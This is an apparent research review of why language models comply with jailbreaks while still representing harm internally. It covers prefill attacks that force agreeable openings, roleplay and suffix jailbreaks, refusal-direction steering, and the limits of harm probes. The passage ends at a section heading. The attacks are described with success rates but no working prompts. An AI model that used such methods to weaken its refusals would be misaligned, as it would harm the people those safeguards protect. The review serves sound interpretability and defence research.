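# Why a language model that recognises a harmful request can still comply: override or down-weighting of the harm signal

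## How a model can recognise harm and still comply

Large language models are programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train chat models further to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help with weapons or fraud. A jailbreak is an input that gets such a model to comply with a harmful request anyway. Some jailbreaks may work by disguising the request so that the model doesn't recognise it as harmful. In other cases, researchers who look inside the model find a pattern that still marks the request as harmful even though the model answers it, and they disagree about why this happens.

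In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) gave Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, 100 harmful requests, and it refused all of them. When Kwon forced the model's replies to open with a few agreeable words and let it continue from there, it complied with 97. Yet a classifier that reads the model's internal state at the end of the prompt gave those same requests an average harm score of 0.975 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.055 for benign requests.

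### What the harm score measures

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long list of numbers for each token. The lists pass through a stack of layers, 28 of them in Qwen2.5-1.5B, and each layer adds something to every list. Part of the addition comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens. The rest comes from a small network, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, which works on each token's list separately. For the token at position t and layer l:

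h(t, l) = h(t, l−1) + attention(t, l) + MLP(t, l)

The numbers h are the model's activations. The model uses the last token's activations at the last layer to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one of these tokens, appends it to the text and runs the model again, so each token of a reply becomes input for the tokens after it.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that someone trains to read a property from activations. Kwon's takes a weighted sum of the activations at the last token of the prompt and squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1:

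score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

The weights w and the constant b come from training on harmful requests from AdvBench and everyday instructions from Alpaca, both public datasets. The usual measure of such a probe is its AUC, the chance that it scores a random harmful request higher than a random benign one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

Kwon ran the same comparison on four small models from three developers.

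| Model | Refusal, plain request | Refusal, forced opening | Probe AUC | Harm score where the model complied | Harm score, benign requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.996 | 0.975 | 0.055 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.98 | 0.05 | 1.000 | 0.981 | 0.048 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 0.63 | 0.00 | 0.990 | 0.958 | 0.044 |
| Phi-3-mini-3.8B | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.998 | 0.907 | 0.122 |

The same pattern appears in SmolLM2, which is weak at refusing to begin with, and in Phi-3-medium, a 14-billion-parameter model with heavy safety training. Phi-3-medium's refusal rate fell from 1.00 to 0.15, and the 34 of 40 requests it complied with still scored 0.96. Qwen2.5-7B resisted better and still refused about a quarter of the requests. Kwon did not test any frontier-size models.

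Kwon counted refusals by looking for stock refusal phrases, so some replies counted as compliant could have been evasions or nonsense. A check of 50 longer replies per model found that most were not. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, 45 of the 48 replies without a refusal phrase contained harmful content. For the other three models, an automatic check, which tends to undercount, found harmful content in 69 to 95 percent of such replies. The refusal rate depended somewhat on the exact wording of the opening, dropping from 100 percent to between 0 and 37 percent across six agreeable openings.

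### What a forced opening cannot change

In a prefill attack, the attacker leaves the request unchanged and writes the start of the model's answer. This is possible wherever the attacker controls the text that the model continues. Prompt-modifying attacks instead change the request or its surroundings, for instance by rewording the request persuasively, adding a string of optimised tokens, or wrapping it in a fictional scene. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) points out that in roleplay attacks, a researcher can vary the scene while keeping the request word for word the same.

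The difference affects what the harm scores above can show. In these models, a token cannot attend to later tokens, so the activations on the prompt depend only on the prompt. A prefill comes after the prompt, so those activations are bit-for-bit identical with and without the attack. Kwon states explicitly that the "intact" harm reading follows from how the model is built and is not a measurement. For the same reason, a monitor that reads the prompt will flag exactly as many requests with a prefill attack as without one, and Kwon does not count that as a detection result either. A prompt-modifying attack can change the activations that the probe reads, so the harm reading may not stay intact.

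In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the harm score was about as high for requests the model complied with (0.975 on average) as for those it refused (0.966). The comparison is limited because the model refused so few requests under the attack that Kwon took the refused group from the condition without a prefill. The two groups therefore consist largely of the same requests. The result is still enough to reject the idea that the model complied because it failed to recognise the harm. It does not establish whether a somewhat higher harm score would make compliance somewhat less likely, which is hard to test with an attack that makes the model comply with nearly every request.

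### Why a probe is not enough

A high probe score means that someone outside the model can read harmfulness from its activations, but the model does not necessarily use that information. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) attributes this problem to the fact that researchers train probes after the model is finished, so nothing ensures that the model uses the information a probe detects. Activations may well contain information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses, a possibility that the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) raises.

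In practice, a probe can rely on features that the model does not use. An experiment in *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split activations into separate features and deleted some of them. Deleting features that both the probe and the model relied on changed the model's output far more often than deleting the same number of random features. Deleting features that only the probe relied on disrupted the probe but did not change the model's behaviour.

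The harm representation is the pattern in the model's activations from which harmfulness can be read. The harm signal is the same pattern considered as an input to the model's decision whether to refuse. A probe can show that the pattern exists, but it can only suggest that the model uses it in that decision.

Probes can also learn something other than harmfulness. *False Sense of Security* (2025) tested probes for malicious requests that were more than 98 percent accurate on data like their training data, but their accuracy fell by 15 to 99 percentage points on data from other sources. Kwon's probe has a milder form of this weakness. Its average score is 0.97 for AdvBench requests but only 0.49 for unsafe requests from XSTest, which are phrased differently. The probe does not simply react to alarming words, since AdvBench requests scored 0.983 with such words and 0.982 without them. Kwon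 argues that the poor transfer cannot create the main result, because the requests on both sides of that comparison come from AdvBench. That seems right, but it also means that 0.975 is a score for AdvBench-style harm, not a general measure of how dangerous the model considers a request.

To find out what the model uses, researchers have to change something inside it and watch the output. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses, and testing those hypotheses with interventions. Three interventions are common in work on refusal.

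- **Steering** adds a fixed list of numbers, a direction, to the activations while the model runs. The usual recipe for a direction is a difference of means: average the activations over harmful requests, average them over harmless ones, and subtract.
- **Activation patching** copies part of the internal state from one run into another. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (2026) used it on Qwen2.5-3B with two requests that differ in one word, asking how to make a bomb or a cake, and mapped the layers and tokens at which a patch brought about a refusal. Some patches recovered only the "I'm" of "I'm sorry", and the model went on to say that it was happy to help. A shift in the first token's probability is thus weak evidence that the decision has changed.
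- **Attention knockout** stops chosen tokens from drawing on chosen others. Kwon's version adds ln(1−λ) to the attention score between the two tokens before the model turns scores into weights. This multiplies the link by 1−λ relative to all others, so λ = 1 cuts it. A fair test also needs a control run that removes an equal amount of attention somewhere else, because any cut disturbs the model a little.

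### Separating harmfulness from refusal

In ordinary data, a model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones, so a probe trained on that data might be detecting either harmfulness or the refusal that the model is about to give. Interventions can determine which. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tried to separate the two in Llama2, Llama3 and Qwen2, three open chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

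Zhao and colleagues began with the chat template, which wraps each request in special tokens that mark where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. They compared the activations at the last token of the request itself (the instruction position) with those at the last template token after it (the post-instruction position). Both tokens can draw on the entire request, but refusal depends heavily on the template. Without the tokens after the request, the refusal rate on AdvBench fell from 100 to 85.3 percent in Llama2, from 96 to 58.9 percent in Llama3 and from 98 to 81.3 percent in Qwen2. This suggested that the models largely interpret the request at its own tokens and form the refusal at the template tokens that follow.

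The clustering test used two kinds of exceptions, harmful requests that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused because they sound harmful, such as a question about how to "kill" the lights in a room. For each position and layer, the team averaged the activations of normal cases to get two centres, one for refused harmful requests and one for accepted harmless ones. They then compared each exception's activations with both centres using cosine similarity, which measures how closely the directions of two lists of numbers match, with 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular and −1 for opposite.

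s(h) = cos(h, refused-harmful centre) − cos(h, accepted-harmless centre)

A positive s puts a request with the refused harmful ones. At the instruction position, the exceptions grouped by content, so accepted harmful requests sat with the other harmful requests and refused harmless requests sat with the other harmless ones. At the post-instruction position, requests instead grouped by whether the model accepted or refused them. Zhao and colleagues also checked the positions in between and the two just before the instruction position. Only the instruction position sorted both kinds of exception by harm in all three models. The models refused almost all of AdvBench, so many of the accepted harmful requests came from a different collection. The team also gathered these requests separately for the two positions, so the two halves of the test do not use identical requests. These differences probably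 do not explain the change in grouping, because it is large.

Next, the team took a difference of means at each position to get a harmfulness direction from the instruction position and a refusal direction from the post-instruction position. In Llama2 the two directions had little in common, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.1. For comparison, requests that the model refused had a similarity of 0.57 with the refusal direction, and requests it accepted had −0.14. Steering along either direction can still make a model refuse harmless requests. In Llama3, steering at the best layer produced 94 percent refusal with the harmfulness direction and 100 percent with the refusal direction. The harmfulness direction was much less effective in Llama2 and Qwen2.

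Two different interventions with the same result could still be acting on the same thing. The reply-inversion task removes this ambiguity. After each request, the team added a question asking whether the request could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. The model therefore has to use a word that sounds like agreement to report harm, and one that sounds like refusal to report none.

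If a direction makes the model judge a request more harmful, adding it should change the model's answer for a harmless request from "No" to "Certainly". Adding the harmfulness direction had this effect. Adding the refusal direction left the answer at "No", as expected if that direction mainly promotes words of refusal regardless of their meaning. For harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No", while subtracting the refusal direction left it unchanged.

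This is much better evidence than a probe score, because a pattern that the model never uses could not have changed its answers. General disruption would be very unlikely to produce opposite answers that each fit the predicted role. If the harmfulness direction had been a faint copy of the refusal direction, both would have pushed the answers the same way.

The harmfulness direction also varies more across kinds of harm than the refusal direction does. Zhao and colleagues computed both directions separately for different kinds of harm. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate and violence had an average similarity of only 0.6 with those for other kinds, while the refusal directions were close to interchangeable, at 0.89. In steering experiments, subtracting the harmfulness direction for hate and violence made the model answer "No" on every test request of that kind, while subtracting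 the one for political campaigning did so on only 32 percent of them. The overall harmfulness direction is therefore an average over several related ones.

In the inversion task, Zhao and colleagues added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question, but they added the refusal direction to all tokens, including the template, because it did almost nothing when added to the request alone. This weakens the comparison, since part of the difference between the two directions' effects could come from where they were added. The question's wording also mattered. The team had to adapt it to each model because small models sometimes ignored it and answered the original request. When a reader of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* asked on the LessWrong forum what would happen without the two fixed answer words, an author replied that the outputs could be mixed, with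 the model sometimes declining to answer at all. Zhao and colleagues call the work an existence proof and say that the two concepts may be interleaved in ways they did not find.

Later work supports the separation between harmfulness and refusal. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found distinct directions for the two in five model families and extended the analysis to models of 70 and 72 billion parameters. In Llama-3.1-8B, however, the two directions lie close together around layer 12 and become nearly perpendicular only in the late layers.

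Kwon's probe reads the last token of the prompt, which appears to be the post-instruction position, where Zhao and colleagues found mostly refusal. Some of the 0.975 harm score could therefore reflect a refusal in preparation. One of Kwon's controls suggests that this isn't the full explanation. On 120 harmless prompts written to sound dangerous, Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 59 percent, but the average probe score was only 0.225, and a probe that simply read refusal should have scored much higher. That average covers both refused and answered prompts, though, and is well above the 0.035 for plain benign ones, so the probe may still pick up some refusal. If so, the model's compliance is even odder, because by the end of the prompt it would have both recognised harm and begun to prepare a refusal, yet a few forced words were enough to make it comply. Those words might outweigh the harm signal, make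 it count for less, or just give the model a compliant text to continue.

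## Override and down-weighting stated exactly

Kwon concludes that a strong forced opening overrides the harm signal and that the model does not down-weight it. Override means the signal keeps its usual influence on the decision but a stronger push towards compliance outweighs it. Down-weighting means the signal is present but each unit of it moves the decision less than usual. Both end in a compliant reply, so refusal rates can separate them only under certain conditions, which an equation helps to work out.

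### Two ways to lower the odds of refusal

The following model is an illustration made for this comparison. It isn't fitted to data, and its numbers were chosen only to keep the arithmetic easy.

log-odds of refusal = b + w·h − a

The log-odds of refusal are the natural logarithm of the probability of refusal divided by the probability of compliance. They equal 0 when refusal and compliance are equally likely, 4.6 when the model refuses 99 percent of the time, and −4.6 when it refuses 1 percent. The harm signal h normally runs from 0 to 1. Its weight w is the harm sensitivity, which is how much the log-odds rise per unit of harm signal. The constant b sets how readily the model refuses when there is no harm signal, and a is the push to comply, which is 0 without an attack.

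Override raises a, and down-weighting lowers w. The two are distinct only if a does not depend on h. If an attack pushed harder on more harmful requests, with a = 4.2h for example, the right-hand side would become b + (w − 4.2)h, which is down-weighting because the coefficient of h falls from w to w − 4.2.

With b = −3 and w = 8, the model gives these refusal rates:

| Condition | a | w | h = 0.95 | h = 0.6 | h = 0.1 |
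|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 8 | 99% | 86% | 10% |
| Strong override | 8 | 8 | 3% | 0.2% | under 0.01% |
| Complete down-weighting | 0 | 0 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Weak override | 4 | 8 | 65% | 10% | 0.2% |
| Partial down-weighting | 0 | 3.8 | 65% | 33% | 7% |

In a test with 100 requests at h = 0.95, the strong override would leave about 3 refusals and complete down-weighting about 5, a difference that chance could easily produce. Testing more requests at the same h would not show which explanation is right, because nobody knows the value of a in advance, and with a = 7.6 instead of 8 both explanations predict the same refusal rate.

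The weaker attacks also produce matching refusal rates at h = 0.95, but the rates differ when the requests are less harmful. At h = 0.6, refusal is 10 percent under override and 33 percent under down-weighting, a difference that 100 requests would usually be enough to detect. Override lowers the log-odds of refusal by the same amount for every request, so the model complies with almost all the requests it was only moderately likely to refuse. Down-weighting lowers the log-odds most for requests with a strong harm signal and barely changes them for harmless requests, which had little signal to reduce.

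A higher refusal threshold is not enough to identify override, because down-weighting can also raise it. The threshold is the amount of harm signal at which refusal becomes more likely than compliance, which in this model is (a − b)/w. It rises from 0.38 without an attack to 0.88 under the weak override and 0.79 under partial down-weighting. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, found a similar pattern in a different task. They asked 44 open models whether using a tool was wise in a given situation, such as a humidifier in a very dry room, and computed by rule how much the tool would help. The point at which a model's fitted curve crossed 50 percent "yes" depended on its general reluctance divided by its sensitivity to the evidence, so a flatter curve could move it by itself. The crossing point can also move without a significant change in slope, as it did when Dong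 and colleagues trained four models to imitate steered copies of themselves.

Some evidence also supports adding up influences on the log-odds scale. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, gave Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 example answers from an undesirable persona, such as a narcissist, while steering its activations towards or away from that persona. They modelled the log-odds of a persona-like answer as the sum of a constant, a term for the steering strength and a term for the number of examples. The predictions correlated at 0.98 with Llama's behaviour on held-out data. Steering shifted the log-odds by a constant amount whatever the examples were, which is the form override takes in the equation above. The formula stopped fitting under very strong steering, and steering had no clear effect on some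 other models. The experiments measured yes-or-no answers about personality, and refusal may not follow the same rule.

### Saturation

A model is saturated when it refuses nearly all prompts or nearly none. At either extreme, a large change in the log-odds of refusal changes the refusal rate only slightly. Kwon compared harmful requests with and without alarming words. Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 100 percent of both groups, while SmolLM2 refused 66 percent of the requests with alarming words and 59 percent of those without. Those 7 points correspond to about 0.3 in log-odds. The same change would take a model from 99.0 to 98.7 percent, or about one refusal fewer in 300 requests. The Qwen result is therefore compatible with an effect as large as the one in SmolLM2.

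Saturation also makes slopes hard to estimate. Kwon fitted a logistic regression, which has the same form as the equation above, to refusals without an attack. The coefficient for harm was 5.12 in Qwen and 2.83 in SmolLM2, but this is poor evidence that Qwen is more sensitive to harm. Because Qwen refused all 240 harmful requests, a plain logistic regression has no finite best coefficient: a larger one always fits slightly better. The value of 5.12 must therefore depend partly on the fitting procedure, for instance on a penalty for large coefficients.

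Signal detection theory separates sensitivity from general readiness to respond, and studies that apply it to refusal run into the same difficulty. Both *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) and *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) adjust the rates so that a 0 or a 1 does not produce an infinite estimate. The usual adjustment adds half a case to the count and one case to the total. If a model refuses every request, the adjusted log-odds then depend on how many requests the researchers tried: they are 5.3 for 100 requests and 7.6 for 1,000.

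Testing for down-weighting requires comparing how steeply refusal rises with harm, with and without the attack. Saturation can hide both slopes when the attack is a forced opening, because models refuse nearly everything without it and nearly nothing with it. If harm still predicts refusal under a milder attack, as Kwon reports, that rules out complete down-weighting but not partial down-weighting, since a weight reduced from 8 to 3.8 would still give a positive slope.

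One remedy is to weaken the attack until the model refuses some harmful requests and complies with others. Kwon did this with a noncommittal opening, under which the model refused 41 of 70 requests and complied with 29. Another remedy is to use requests that vary in how harmful they are. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* uses 300 requests on ten topics at five levels of harm, and takes the highest level from AdvBench. The harmful requests in Kwon's forced-opening experiments also come from AdvBench, so they would all be at that level, where override and down-weighting are hardest to tell apart. But the levels people assign may not match the model's own harm signal, so a researcher would still have to measure h for each request.

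Instead of counting refusals, researchers can also calculate the log-odds of refusal from the model's next-token probabilities. The "refusal metric" in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) is the log-odds of the combined probability of tokens that typically begin a refusal. *Steering to Say No* (2026) uses the same kind of score in models that handle both images and text, and finds shifts in the tendency to refuse that a refusal rate would miss. A drop in the probability of refusal from 99.99 to 99 percent can go unnoticed in a test with 100 requests, but it halves the log-odds from 9.2 to 4.6.

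This score describes how a reply is likely to begin, and not all refusals begin the same way. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) used the log-probability of the opening "I can't" in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. That measure accounted for about 88 percent of refusals, and its AUC for separating refusals from other replies was only 0.764. After a forced opening, the model is also in the middle of a sentence, where words of refusal may be unlikely for grammatical reasons, whatever has happened to the harm signal.

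Graded requests help only if the model's decision depends on the degree of harm. In the tool experiment, Dong and colleagues found that models reacted mostly to whether a tool would make things worse, not to how much it would help. The rate of "yes" answers jumped at one point on the scale and was flat on either side. If refusal works like that, a model could treat requests at h = 0.6 and h = 0.95 almost identically, whether or not there is an attack, and the equation would be too smooth to describe its decisions.

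### Predictions of the four explanations

The attack could also damage the harm signal itself, which would lower h and leave b, w and a unchanged. Passive continuation is harder to place in the equation because it concerns where the change comes from. In this explanation, the model complies because it is extending text that already reads as compliant, as any language model would. This could appear as a large value of a, or as a smaller w if harm has little influence on how the text continues. Refusal rates from a chat model therefore cannot distinguish passive continuation from the other explanations. Kwon calls the refusal decision "overpowered" but does not take the word to imply an active mechanism.

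| Explanation | Requests with graded harm | Benign requests | Harm signal added | Attack's influence removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Override | Log-odds rise with harm as steeply as usual, from a lower starting point | Mistaken refusals become much rarer | Each unit has its usual effect, and enough of it restores refusal | Refusal returns |
| Down-weighting | Log-odds rise less steeply, or not at all if w = 0 | Mistaken refusals change little where h is low | Each unit has less effect, or none if w = 0 | Refusal returns |
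| Passive continuation | Harm matters only as far as it affects ordinary text prediction | The model continues a compliant opening in the same way | Little effect specific to harm, though any disturbance may break the continuation | The compliant text breaks off even in a base model, which has no safety training, and only a safety-trained model then refuses |
| Damaged signal | Requests score lower on h, and refusal falls along the usual curve | Little change where h is already low | Each unit has its usual effect | The harm reading recovers, and refusal with it |

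Adding harm signal is the most useful of these tests when an attack is very strong, because it can move the model out of saturation. In the illustrative model, adding 0.5 to h at h = 0.95 raises refusal from 3 to 65 percent under the strong override, but refusal stays at 5 percent under complete down-weighting. The test does not distinguish override from a damaged signal, because that requires measuring h directly.

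Removing the attack's influence does not distinguish override from down-weighting, since refusal should return to 99 percent under both. It is more useful for testing passive continuation, if the researchers also run the experiment on a base model. Models refuse few benign requests even without an attack, so that refusal rate has little room to fall. Harmless requests that sound dangerous are a better choice because Qwen2.5-1.5B refused over half of them without an attack, so the rate can move in either direction.

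### A competitor at one stage can be a loss of weight at the next

The equation so far treats the decision as a single step. But an attack that only adds a competing signal at one point in the model can reduce the weight of the harm signal at a later point, through either of two ordinary operations inside these models.

Attention is one of them. When the model processes a token, each attention unit, or head, gives every token it can read a score s. A function called softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 1:

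share of token i = e^(s_i) / sum of e^(s_j) over all tokens j

The head then adds up the information from all the tokens, weighting each by its share of the attention. Suppose one token carries the harm signal and scores 2, and ten other tokens score 0. Since e² is about 7.39, the harm token gets 7.39/(7.39 + 10), or 42 percent of the attention. If an attack adds twenty tokens that score 1, the total rises by 20 × 2.72, and the harm token's share falls to 10 percent, even though its score is still 2 and still the highest.

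When the head compares scores, this looks like override, because the harm token is unchanged but the other tokens together now outweigh it. At the next stage it looks like down-weighting, because the harm information arrives at about a quarter of its former strength. If the refusal decision depended on this head alone, w would drop from 8 to about 1.9, and refusal at h = 0.95 would fall from 99 to about 24 percent. A researcher who measured h after this head would find that it had fallen and might conclude that the attack had damaged the signal. The equation contains only the product w·h, so it cannot determine which description is right.

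*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues, 2024) proves that such dilution is unavoidable if the input becomes long enough and the scores stay within fixed limits. With n tokens and a gap δ between the highest and lowest score, no token's share of attention can exceed e^δ/n at the usual softmax setting. On a computer program of about 4,000 tokens, the average gap across the heads of Gemma 7B was 5.82, and a head with that gap could give no single token more than about 8 percent of its attention. But the gap varied widely between heads, and at the largest, 32.74, the limit has no practical effect for an input of this length.

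A token can keep its share of attention only if its score rises as the number of tokens grows. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) shows that the required lead over the other tokens grows with the logarithm of their number. In the example above, the harm token would need a score of about 3.9 instead of 2 to get back to 42 percent. *Attention Slipping* (2025) provides some evidence that attention to harmful content falls in real attacks, across several kinds of jailbreak.

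A smaller share of attention does not always matter. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (2023) points out that a head can discard what irrelevant tokens contribute. The output is then weaker but has the same content, and a later normalisation step can restore its strength. This works only if the activations contain little else at that point.

Normalisation can also weaken a signal. Most current models rescale a token's activations to a standard length before each attention or MLP step. *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (2024) compares the two common versions. RMSNorm only changes the length, while the older LayerNorm first subtracts the average of the activations, which the paper reports is redundant once a model is in use.

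Suppose the activations have length 5 and the harm component has length 3, which is 3/5 = 0.60 of the overall length. An attack adds a component of length 12 at right angles to all existing components. The new overall length is √(5² + 12²) = 13, so the harm component is now 3/13 ≈ 0.23 of it. Before normalisation, the harm component still has length 3, but alongside a competing component four times as long. Normalisation then reduces the effect of each unit of harm signal on whatever reads it next to less than half of what it was.

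A competing signal can weaken the harm signal without itself favouring compliance. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines a few positions in the activations whose values are far larger than the rest. In some models, the learned multipliers that RMSNorm applies to these positions are tiny, 0.006 in one case compared with an average near 1. The large values therefore contribute almost nothing directly, but they shrink the other values. When Qiu and colleagues capped the values at 100 or less in a standard 2-billion-parameter model, training failed, which suggests that the model needed this rescaling. Most of the large values occur in the same positions whatever the input. These results show that language models rescale signals in this way, but not that jailbreaks exploit it.

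Normalisation rescales activations before each attention or MLP step, which removes information about their original overall size. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) notes that the steps' contributions may therefore be too small when the activations are already large. A layer that adds a fixed amount of harm signal would then have less influence after an attack that enlarges the activations, even if it detected the harm as well as before.

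Down-weighting need not prevent a probe from finding the harm signal. *GAIN* (2026), which adapts models by multiplying their activations, draws on neuroscience research in which a linear classifier can still read a signal after it is scaled. A probe trained after the rescaling can use larger weights and may be as accurate as before. A probe trained earlier and not adjusted would give lower scores. A new probe can therefore be highly accurate even when the signal has been heavily down-weighted.

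A researcher who claims override or down-weighting therefore has to name the stage where they measure the harm signal and the stage where something outweighs or weakens it. If they test the claim by adding harm signal, they also have to name the stage where they add it. If they add it after the attack has weakened the original signal, the addition has its full effect and down-weighting looks like override. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* measures harm recognition and refusal separately, and states that its intervention effects do not establish that the roleplay works through either.

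### What else can change the slope

The value of w depends on the units of h. If someone doubled every harm score, w would drop from 8 to 4 with no change in the model's behaviour. Comparing slopes with and without an attack therefore requires the same probe and scale in both conditions.

Another drawback of probe scores between 0 and 1 is that they bunch together near the ends. A score of 0.97 corresponds to 3.5 before the probe squeezes it into that range, and 0.99 corresponds to 4.6, so two requests can look almost equally harmful on the squeezed scale but differ clearly on the original one. The slope may be roughly constant on one scale and change along the other, and there is no general reason to assume that the model's decision follows the probe's scale.

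If the probe measures h with random error, the slope looks smaller and refusal seems to depend less on harm than it does. This happens because some requests with high scores have less harm signal than their scores suggest, and some with low scores have more. An attack that makes the probe less reliable could therefore produce apparent down-weighting. This mainly affects attacks that modify the prompt, because a prefill leaves the activations on the prompt unchanged.

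Uneven attacks have a similar effect. Suppose an attack is pure override, with w still at 8, but its push varies between requests with a standard deviation of 3 in log-odds. A curve fitted to all the requests together would have a slope of only about 3.9, nearly the same as in the partial down-weighting example. Researchers could avoid this confusion by adding several different amounts of the harm signal to each request and fitting a separate curve for each one. The attack's push would then be the same at every point on a curve, and the slope would depend only on w.

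## The view that a competing drive overrides the harm signal

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed that many jailbreaks succeed because they force a chat model to choose between refusing and doing what the rest of its training rewards. They called this failure "competing objectives", and the override explanation grew out of their proposal.

"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" distinguishes competing objectives from mismatched generalisation, in which a model can understand an input that its safety training never covered, such as a request in an unusual encoding. The model then answers as if safety were irrelevant, so there may be no harm signal to override.

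Wei and colleagues tested both ideas on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 with 32 harmful requests. One attack told the model to begin its reply with an agreeable phrase. Unlike with a prefill, the model writes the phrase itself. With GPT-4, the attack worked on 22 percent of the requests, compared with 6 percent when the phrase was a neutral greeting and 3 percent without any attack. A second attack, which banned the usual wording of refusals, worked on 25 percent, and on none when the team reversed the rules. With Claude v1.3, the first attack never worked and the second worked on 16 percent of requests. The numbers are small (22 percent of 32 is 7 requests), but they suggest that the content of the instructions matters.

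The explanation for the first attack has two steps. The model follows the instruction about the opening because training penalises it for refusing harmless instructions. It then continues with an answer because a refusal rarely follows such an opening in ordinary text. The second step is very close to passive continuation, so the original idea of competing objectives already combined two explanations that later researchers have tried to separate. Wei and colleagues could not examine the internals of either model, and they describe their evidence as "indirect confirmation".

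The idea remains a hypothesis. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the two failures a prominent hypothesis and says the reasons safeguards fail are still poorly understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) describes competing objectives as an attack that stimulates helpfulness and so "relatively" weakens safety constraints. That description would fit override and down-weighting equally well.

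### Toxic and jailbreak concepts

Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *JBShield*, looked for both the harm signal and the competing drive in the activations of five open models (Mistral-7B, Vicuna-7B, Vicuna-13B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B). They used nine attacks that modify the prompt, including prompts shared on social media and translated and encoded requests.

To find what they call the toxic concept, they paired harmful requests with benign ones at random and subtracted the activations e at the last token:

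d_i = e(harmful request i) − e(benign request i)

The researchers stacked the differences into a matrix and used singular value decomposition, which finds the main patterns in a matrix, to get the direction that accounts for most of the variation. Multiplying this direction by the matrix the model uses to score next tokens shows which words the direction promotes. The researchers then repeated this with jailbreak prompts in place of the plain harmful requests, which gave a toxic concept for each attack. They got the jailbreak concept from the difference between jailbreak prompts and plain harmful requests.

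At layer 24 of Mistral-7B, the toxic concept from plain harmful requests promoted words such as "caution" and "warning". The jailbreak concepts often promoted "sure" or "yes", while the one for a roleplay attack promoted "character" and "persona". Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model still recognises the harm in a jailbreak prompt, but that the jailbreak concept overrides it.

The evidence that the model recognises harm is uneven across the nine attacks. The toxic concepts for four attacks promoted the word "caution". The concepts for three others promoted words of apology or regret, mixed with words such as "sure" or "decode". The concepts for the remaining two, prompts from social media and an attack that only hints at the request, promoted no clear warning or apology.

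A harder test used 850 roleplay prompts in which the team had replaced the harmful request with a harmless one, so the toxic concept should have been absent. The detector still found it in 81 percent of these prompts in both Mistral-7B and Vicuna-13B, compared with 3 to 9 percent in the other three models. The roleplay text alone can therefore trigger the detector in Mistral-7B and Vicuna-13B, which makes an active toxic concept poor evidence that the model has recognised a harmful request.

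In the more informative experiment, Zhang and colleagues changed the activations. When the detector found both concepts, they added the toxic direction at one layer and subtracted the jailbreak direction at another. The amount they added equalled the average gap between harmful and benign requests. They also tested each step alone. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded, averaged over all models and attacks.

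| | Jailbreak concept unchanged | Jailbreak concept weakened |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic concept unchanged | 61% | 12% |
| Toxic concept strengthened | 13% | 2% |

If the toxic direction carries the harm signal, complete down-weighting cannot be right, because strengthening the signal would then have no effect. The table also allows a rough test of whether the two steps act independently. If every failed attack is counted as a refusal, strengthening the toxic concept raises the log-odds of refusal by about 2.3, and weakening the jailbreak concept raises them by about 2.4. If these effects simply add up, as they should under override, both steps together should leave 1.3 percent of attacks successful, which is close to the 2 percent in the table. If weakening the jailbreak concept had instead restored the weight of the harm signal, strengthening the toxic concept should have had more effect, making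 the combined effect larger than the sum.

This is probably the best support for override in these data, but it is weak. The averages combine very different results. On Mistral-7B, the attack that only hints at the request still succeeded every time after either step alone, and never after both. On Vicuna-13B, an attack with an optimised suffix succeeded 58 percent of the time when the team only strengthened the toxic concept, and never when they only weakened the jailbreak concept. For five of the attacks, the team also generated new prompts against the defended model, so the cells of the table don't all use the same prompts.

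The toxic direction may also partly represent refusal. It comes from the last token of the prompt, and Zhao and colleagues found that activations at the end of the chat template mostly reflect refusal. Words such as "disclaimer" and "sorry" would also fit a refusal direction. If the direction does partly represent refusal, adding it makes the model more likely to refuse regardless of how much weight the harm signal has. The two effects would then add up under down-weighting as well, and the table would not rule out even complete down-weighting.

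Kwon objects that this account cannot explain a prefill attack, which adds no jailbreak concept to the prompt that could override the harm signal. The objection limits what Zhang and colleagues can explain, but a competing drive could still arise from the words forced into the start of the model's response, which directly supply the kind of agreement that many of the jailbreak concepts promote.

Under override, adding harm signal can restore refusal even if the attack left the original signal intact. Strengthening the toxic concept therefore doesn't presuppose that the attack has weakened it, although Kwon also argues that it does.

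### Attention heads for continuation and refusal

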